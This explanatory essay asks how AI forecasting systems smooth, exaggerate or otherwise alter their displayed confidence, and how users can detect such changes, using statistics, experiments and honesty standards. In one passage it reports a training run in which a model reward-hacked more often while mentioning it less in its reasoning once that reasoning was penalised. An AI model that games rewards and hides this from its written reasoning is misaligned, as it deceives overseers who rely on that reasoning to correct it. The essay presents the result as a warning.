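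Moody's publishes faster signals alongside its ratings by putting some borrowers on a watchlist for a possible change and giving others a positive or negative outlook. Borrowers on the watchlist for a downgrade defaulted about as often as borrowers rated two notches lower, and those with a negative outlook about as often as borrowers one notch lower. Readers who look only at the rating miss changes that Moody's has already noticed. Adjusting the rating for these signals makes it more accurate but less stable.

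### How smoothed returns make a fund look safer

Smoothing can also make an adviser look more skilled. Many hedge funds own assets that rarely trade, so their managers have to estimate what the assets are worth, often from old prices. In 2004 the economists Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov modelled the result as a weighted average of recent returns:

reported return = θ₀R(t) + θ₁R(t − 1) + θ₂R(t − 2).

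Here R(t) is the fund's true return in month t, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the fund loses 10% in one month and nothing afterwards, it reports losses of about 5%, 3% and 2%, so its worst month looks half as bad as it was. After the first report, an investor who knows the weights can see that about another 5% in losses is still to come.

Smoothing reduces the variation in reported returns without changing their average. If the true returns are independent from month to month, smoothing multiplies the standard deviation by √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.62. Investors often judge a manager by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation. This fund's monthly Sharpe ratio rises by 62%, although the manager has earned nothing extra and the investors bear the same risk.

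The effect nearly disappears over longer periods, because the whole loss eventually appears in the accounts. Smoothing with these weights lowers the standard deviation of yearly returns by only about 3.5%, compared with 38% for monthly returns. An investor can look for smoothing by checking whether a fund's yearly returns vary much more than one would expect from its monthly returns.

Getmansky, Lo and Makarov thought hard-to-value assets were the most likely reason for smoothed returns, but that managers might also smooth them deliberately. Honest and dishonest managers can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't prove an intention to mislead. Likewise, if an AI vendor's steady figures impress its customers, that alone doesn't prove the vendor meant to mislead them.

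### Undoing a filter you know

If the vendor says that it uses exponential smoothing and gives the value of a, the official can recover the model's estimate. Rearranging the smoothing formula gives

p(t) = [s(t) − (1 − a)·s(t − 1)] / a,

where s is the displayed figure and p is the model's estimate. After the jump from 20% to 80%, a display with a = 0.3 shows 38% and then 50.6%. The estimate behind the second figure is (0.506 − 0.7 × 0.38) / 0.3 = 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.80. The official doesn't have to wait for the display to climb.

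Rounding makes the recovered estimate less precise. If the display rounds to the nearest whole percentage, each figure can be half a point out, and the recovered estimate can be nearly three points out with a = 0.3 and almost ten with a = 0.1. If the display rounds to the nearest 5%, the error can reach 14 points even with a = 0.3. So a vendor that smooths heavily and shows round numbers hides much of the estimate even if it publishes the formula.

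Using the wrong value of a causes a larger error. An official who thinks that a is 0.5 will calculate 63% instead of 80%. An official who guesses too low may notice the mistake, because in this case a = 0.2 implies an impossible estimate of 101%, and lower values imply even higher estimates.

The official can sometimes work out the value of a from the display. While the model's estimate stays still, each change in the smoothed figure is (1 − a) times the one before. The display next rises from 50.6% to 59.4%, so its last two rises are 12.6 and 8.8 points. The second is 0.7 times the first, which gives a = 0.3. An auditor with access to the system could find a more reliably by running the system on an old storm whose forecast changed suddenly and then settled, and timing how long the display takes to catch up.

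A threshold can't be undone in the same way. If the display changes only when the estimate has moved by ten points, an unchanged 35% means only that the estimate is between 25% and 45%. The same is true of an unchanged credit rating.

Recovering the unsmoothed estimate also brings back its noise. This doesn't justify keeping the formula secret, because an official who dislikes the noise can keep using the smoothed figure.

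### Detecting a filter you don't know

If the vendor doesn't say whether it smooths the estimates, the official can check whether changes in the display predict later changes. A rational adviser's revisions should be uncorrelated with its earlier ones, and Nordhaus tested economic forecasts this way. If the model's estimates contain no noise, exponential smoothing with weight a on the newest estimate makes the correlation between successive revisions 1 − a, or 0.7 when a = 0.3.

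Noise pushes the correlation the other way. A figure that is accidentally too high today will probably fall tomorrow, so a noisy, unsmoothed system has revisions that tend to reverse. If real changes have variance q per update and the noise has variance r, as before, the correlation between successive revisions of the display is

[(1 − a)q − a²r] / (q + 2ar).

The table gives the results for noise with a standard deviation of five points, as in the earlier examples.

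| Typical real change per update | Correlation without smoothing | Correlation with a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.49 | −0.10 |
| 2 points | −0.46 | 0.03 |
| 5 points | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| 10 points | −0.17 | 0.59 |

The correlation is zero when a²/(1 − a) = q/r, which is also when a is set most accurately. So the test detects only smoothing that is above or below the most accurate amount. A positive correlation means that the display smooths too much for the evidence it receives, and a negative one means that it smooths too little and still contains removable noise. With a = 0.3, the test finds almost nothing when real changes are about two points, but it easily detects the excess smoothing when they are about ten.

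The test needs many questions because, as with the test of total movement, a single sequence of revisions provides very little evidence. The official's week has only five revisions, and they alternate between rises and falls even after smoothing with a = 0.3. With 100 independent pairs of revisions, a correlation has to be above about 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test would detect the correlations in the last two rows of the table but not those in the first two.

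Counting how often two revisions go in the same direction is simpler but can mislead, because it ignores their size. In the earlier example of the politician who might commit a gaffe, most pairs of revisions go the same way even though the observer is perfectly rational. The test has to account for size so that the rare large falls balance the many small rises. It also has to include questions that ended badly, because an auditor who looked only at elections the politician won would wrongly conclude that the observer updated too slowly.

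A positive correlation could come from the vendor smoothing the display or from the model reacting too slowly to evidence, as many human forecasters do. The loss of accuracy is the same for the official in both cases, but the vendor can switch off a filter in a minute, while a slow model needs correction or retraining.

### When training changes what a model discloses

An unsmoothed estimate can be recovered only if one exists behind the display. If the vendor has trained the model itself to revise less, its output may already be smoothed, with no better figure stored anywhere. A result from Google shows how training that targets a model's words can go wrong, but it is only an analogy here because it concerns what a model discloses about its own behaviour, not smoothed confidence.

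Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), language about reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

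If the signs rose in proportion to the shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That suggests penalizing the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

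Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. A penalty on changes in stated confidence might do similar damage by teaching a model to repeat a figure that the evidence no longer supports. But the run is weak evidence for this, because it was small, didn't involve probabilities, and penalised misbehaviour, so the model could gain by staying silent. A vendor could test the idea directly by giving the same evidence to a copy of the model that had not seen the original's earlier figures. If the copy gave 80% while the original still gave 40%, the original would be understating the effect of the new evidence.

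### Logs, and who would rather not share them

Most of this work would be unnecessary if the vendor kept a log of the unsmoothed estimates. An auditor could then compare each estimate with the displayed figure, see how long real changes took to appear, and calculate the Brier score of both. If the log also recorded the model version and the evidence available at each update, the auditor could distinguish jumps that followed new observations from jumps that came with a new model. Logging several runs on the same evidence would also show how much of the movement was noise.

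Investigators of Flight 006 had a record of this kind. The crew believed their attitude instruments had failed and the other three engines had lost power. The flight recorder helped the NTSB establish that those engines had kept running throughout, and it showed how far the control wheel had turned while the autopilot was hiding the problem. But investigators read it only afterwards, too late to help the crew.

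A vendor can't solve this by asking the official to read the log every day, either. Plant managers used to make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It would be better to have software compare the estimate with the display and raise an alert when they differ too much. Suppose the threshold is 15 points. With noise of five points and a = 0.3, false alerts would come less than once in 10,000 updates. A real jump of 30 points would set off the alert at the first update about 94% of the time, compared with 27% for an alert based on ten-point changes in the smoothed display.

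Vendors have reasons to keep such a log to themselves. It would show customers how noisy the system is and exactly when a new model changed its advice. After a bad decision, a lawyer could use it to show that the system had estimated 80% while showing the official 38%. One respectable reason is that competitors could use a detailed record of estimates to copy the model. Vendors could limit that risk by showing the log only to an auditor, in confidence, so the risk doesn't justify having no log.

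Customers may not push for disclosure either. Borrowers pay Moody's to rate them, with fees in 2006 ranging from $1,500 to $2.4 million, and Moody's reports that they strongly prefer stable ratings. Investors bear the cost of a late downgrade, and many of them pay the agency nothing. Hedge fund managers similarly benefit from smooth returns, which attract investors who would avoid a fund that looked riskier.

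Even the school official might prefer not to have the log. If the school stays open in a blizzard, a display that showed 38% gives the official a good excuse, which a logged estimate of 80% that the official could have looked up would undermine. The parents and the school board have the most to gain from the log, but they don't buy the system and may not know that it smooths its figures. To get the log, the school board would have to require it in the contract before the vendor installs the system.

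## Altering the stated confidence or explaining the change

A log can record that the system estimated 80% while the display showed 38%, but people still have to judge whether the vendor was wrong to show 38%. The best argument for showing a figure other than the model's estimate is that the official needs to make a good decision about the school, not get a good Brier score. If people misuse accurate figures in predictable ways, an inaccurate figure might lead them to better decisions.

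Suppose the official's own guess is a 10% chance of heavy snow, the system's estimate is 50%, and the official has no information that the system lacks. The official averages the two and gets 30%. Because this is below the 33% threshold, the school stays open at an expected cost of 3, whereas closing it would have cost 2. If the display had shown 70%, the official would have reached 40% and closed the school. Showing the false figure raises the expected Brier score by 0.04 and lowers the expected cost to the school by 1.

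### Exaggerating confidence to improve answers

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks. People had to identify the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, decide whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or guess someone's income level from census data. Each question had two possible answers, and people moved a pointer along a scale between them to show how sure they were. They then saw where the advice fell on the scale and could move the pointer again. They knew the advice was right about 80% of the time, but they never learned whether a particular answer was right. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people and was roughly calibrated.

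From nearly 8,000 answers, the researchers built a model of how people use advice. One part predicts whether a person will change their answer at all, which people did between 35% and 56% of the time, depending on the task. The other part predicts how far they will move. The researchers then searched for the displayed confidence that would lead this simulated person to the best final answers. If p is the original confidence in one of the two answers and A is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the display shows

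1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is αA + β if A is positive and αA − β if A is negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the figure doesn't change. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% becomes 80% and 40% becomes 20%. The formula never moves a figure across 50%, so the advice still favours the same answer. The best version had a large β, which made even hesitant advice look confident.

In simulation, the exaggerated advice raised people's final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers then recruited 50 Americans for each task and gave each either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two tasks with British participants, exaggeration added 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. The improvement across both countries is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009).

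The method probably worked because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. People working alone got between 64% and 73% of the questions right, yet they often ignored advice that was right more often than that. In the simulations, the gain grew from 0.7 to 3.1 points as the accuracy of the advice rose from 75% to 85%. Exaggerating the advice's confidence could easily do harm where the person knows more than the system. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their altered advice can mislead people and write that the method is not yet suitable for practical use.

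A second approach corrects for people's tendency to treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If people treat a displayed 90% as 80%, the vendor could display 90% when the estimate is 80%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction with rain forecasts and loan applications. People's decisions followed the predictions more closely with the correction than with calibration alone, although their trust ratings hardly differed. People may follow predictions more closely without making better decisions, and the rain experiment could not show which choices were right because people only rated how likely they were to cancel an imaginary outing.

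### When a calibrated figure leads to the wrong decision

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even perfectly calibrated confidence can keep a rational person from making the best decisions. A rational person here becomes more willing to act as either the system's confidence or their own rises.

Suppose the official worries about snow whenever the clouds look dark, but dark clouds in this town usually bring rain. Of the days when the system gives a 40% chance of heavy snow, the official is worried on half and calm on the other half. It snows heavily on 20% of the days when the official is worried and 60% of the days when the official is calm. The average is 40%, so the system is calibrated.

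The best policy is to close the school when calm and open it when worried, which gives an average loss of 1.6, but no sensible official would choose it. The average loss is 2 for always closing, 2.4 for always opening, and 2.8 for closing only when worried.

The remedy is to ask for the official's own view first and calibrate the system separately for each answer. The display would then show 60% on the calm days and 20% on the worried ones. Both figures are calibrated and more informative than 40% was, and unlike exaggeration, this doesn't require a false figure.

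Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the argument on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and stated their confidence. The player then saw the AI's confidence, which was calibrated by design, and could change the guess. For some players the game chose misleading cards. It tended to show them too many red cards when the pile had fewer than the AI's figure suggested, and too few when it had more. Their confidence therefore fitted badly with the AI's, as the worried official's does.

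Players in this group who first guessed wrong were less likely to correct their guess after seeing the AI's figure than players in the groups whose confidence fitted better. The gap was at least 15 percentage points, but the groups had also seen different cards, so differences in the players' own evidence may explain part of it.

A cleaner comparison is between two groups who saw equally misleading cards. For one group, the researchers used data from 302 earlier players to adjust the AI's confidence to allow for the players' own. This cut the worst misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved the players' final guesses by only about two percentage points. For players whose first guess had been wrong, the evidence of any improvement was weak. The researchers expect a finer adjustment to do better. Alignment may also help over time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*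 (2026) proves that people can learn the best policy more efficiently when the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with their own.

### Why these results don't support smoothing

All of these alterations depend on knowing how people use the figure, which varies from person to person. The official who moves only halfway toward the advice needed 20 extra points to make the right decision, but a colleague might take every figure at face value. If the estimate is 20% and the vendor adds the same 20 points, the colleague closes the school at a loss of 2, when the expected loss from opening it was 1.2.

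The right alteration also depends on the decision. Vodrahalli and colleagues wanted people to pick the likelier of two answers, so 50% was the natural dividing line, but the official's threshold is 33%. With α = 1 and β = 1, their formula would turn every estimate between 33% and 50% into a figure between 16% and 27%, so an official who trusted the display would keep the school open on days when closing is cheaper. The vendor could fit the formula to the school's costs, but a district with different costs would need a different formula.

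Exaggeration can also make advice much more volatile. If the estimate rises from 49% to 51%, the same formula moves the display from 26% to 74%. Smoothing does the opposite, so the experiments on exaggeration don't support smoothing and, if anything, count against it. Suppose the official and the system both start at 20%, and the estimate jumps to 80%. An official who moves halfway towards the smoothed 38% ends up at 29% and keeps the school open, with an expected loss of 4.8, compared with 2 for closing it.

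A similar argument for smoothing would need evidence that people overreact to changes. Some people may, but the students in Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiments gave the newer forecast most of the weight, as they should have.

The gain from exaggeration may not last either. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people no feedback and did not study how they adapt. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right, and told them after each of 50 trials whether it was. With an overconfident AI, people learned to discount the exaggeration, and their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about as high as with an ordinary AI (86%). Once people discount exaggerated advice, the gain disappears, and they will also misread any vendor who states confidence honestly.

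People found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant a wrong answer. In that condition, 44% still hadn't adapted by the later trials. Smoothing may also be hard to learn because people have to remember yesterday's display to interpret today's. With a = 0.3, a display of 38% means an estimate of 80% if yesterday's display was 20%, but an estimate of 10% if it was 50%.

Understating confidence can also be useful if the aim is to teach. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer, before and after practising with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Some saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. Others saw calibrated probabilities or just its answers. When the novices later worked alone, only those who had seen the understated probabilities were better calibrated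 than before. Their calibration error, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, but their accuracy improved no more than anyone else's.

Overstating confidence may therefore work best for a decision today, while understating it may work best for training future officials. A vendor that alters the figure has to choose between the two, usually without knowing which official is reading it.

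### Ranges

The vendor can help the official interpret the figure instead of changing it, for example by showing a range. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested ranges on 51 gig drivers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash. For seven days, each driver could use one of four versions of a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The table gives average trust on a five-point scale and an index of whether drivers kept relying on the tool from day to day. The daily figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

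| Version | Trust before use | Daily trust | Continued reliance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings for the week | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Average earnings for each day | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Weekly average with a range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range with more cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

The researchers had expected ranges to reduce trust by drawing attention to possible errors. Ranges instead significantly increased trust before the drivers had used the tool, but this effect was no longer significant in the daily ratings and had disappeared by the end of the trial. Daily totals and cautious wording did not raise trust, but drivers who saw them were significantly more likely to keep relying on the tool than drivers who saw only the weekly average.

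Each version had only about a dozen users, and 18 of the 51 drivers dropped out before the end, so these differences are uncertain. Ranges can also mislead. In interviews, three drivers admitted focusing on the optimistic end, and one lost trust because the pessimistic end seemed too low to believe. The estimates came from one month of past data and did not change as new data arrived, so the trial can't show whether a range makes people more tolerant of revisions.

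Explaining a change might help users if it shows them which revisions are too small to matter. With noise of five percentage points, two runs on the same evidence will differ by more than 14 points only about one time in 20. If the display included that 14-point threshold, the official would see that the ten-point changes on Sunday and Monday could easily be noise, but that the changes of 15, 20 and 15 points on the next three days probably were not.

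### Reasons, trends and update times

A stated reason would help most on Wednesday, when the figure fell from 45% to 25%. The vendor can find the reason by running Tuesday's model on Wednesday's observations. If the old model gives 41%, the new observations account for about four points of the fall and the new model for the other 16. Averaging several runs of each model would reduce noise in the comparison. The display could then show "4 points from new observations, 16 from a software update", and the official would know to call the road crew before trusting the lower figure.

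This is safer than asking a language model why its answer changed, because the model can write a plausible explanation unrelated to the cause. A made-up reason could be worse than none, because explanations also made people in Kim and colleagues' study less inclined to ask follow-up questions.

A small graph of the past week would put each change in context, so the official wouldn't have to remember Tuesday's figure to notice Wednesday's fall. Pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment benefited from an updated display of confidence, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of seeing a trend. But people might expect the line to continue in the same direction, given the trend effect that Hohle and Teigen describe. If the figure is not smoothed, the vendor could add a note that the next one will, on average, be the same.

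Updating at fixed times, as the National Hurricane Center does every six hours, reduces the number of changes without mixing old estimates into new ones. Noise adds movement at every update, so five updates a week would add only a quarter as much as 20. Each figure is as accurate as the model can make it when it appears, and the official knows how old it is. But the figure goes out of date between updates, so the vendor would need an exception for large changes, such as a storm that turns towards the town at noon.

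The vendor can also show the latest and the smoothed figures together. Moody's does something like this when it keeps a rating steady but puts the borrower on a watchlist. After the jump from 20% to 80%, the official would see both 80% and 38%. An official who averaged the two, as the students in Su and colleagues' study roughly did, would settle on 59%. That adds 0.044 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.176 for relying on the smoothed figure alone. Clear labels might reduce the error further by showing that the smoothed figure is older, so that the official doesn't treat the two as equally good opinions.

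Extra information doesn't have to confuse people. Burgeno and Joslyn's students made better decisions when they saw probabilities alongside changing snowfall forecasts.

### Honesty, disclosure and the law

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, treats calibration as part of honesty and says Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". If a vendor built the snow system on Claude and told it to report 38% when it believed 80%, Claude would break this standard by complying. Exaggerating its confidence would also break the standard, even if doing so led to better decisions.

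OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

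These standards apply only to what a model tells people, so a vendor can follow them and still smooth the figure afterwards in its own software. Whether that is honest depends mainly on whether the vendor discloses it. Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening, which is a useful test for vendors as well as models.

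If the display reads "Chance of heavy snow: 38%", the official will naturally mistake this smoothed figure for the system's latest estimate. If it reads "Weighted average of recent estimates: 38%. Latest estimate: 80%", both statements are true and the official can choose between them. Mentioning the smoothing on page 40 of the contract falls somewhere in between. The person who signed the contract has agreed to the smoothing, but the official who reads the display may never have heard of it.

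Disclosure also shows which alterations are worth keeping. An official who knows that a figure is smoothed may still prefer it, for example because it is easier to plan around. Exaggeration probably depends more on people not knowing about it, because a sensible official who is told that the vendor turns 60% into 80% will convert the figure back.

The European Union's AI Act also bears on smoothing in high-risk systems. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system can correctly interpret its output. They probably couldn't do this with a smoothed figure unless they knew it was smoothed. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. This requirement concerns how well the system performs, not whether its answers stay the same, so it doesn't justify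 keeping advice steady. If a forecast stays at 35% while a storm approaches, it becomes less accurate, and the system's performance becomes less consistent.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Vendors should check which dates are in force before relying on either article.
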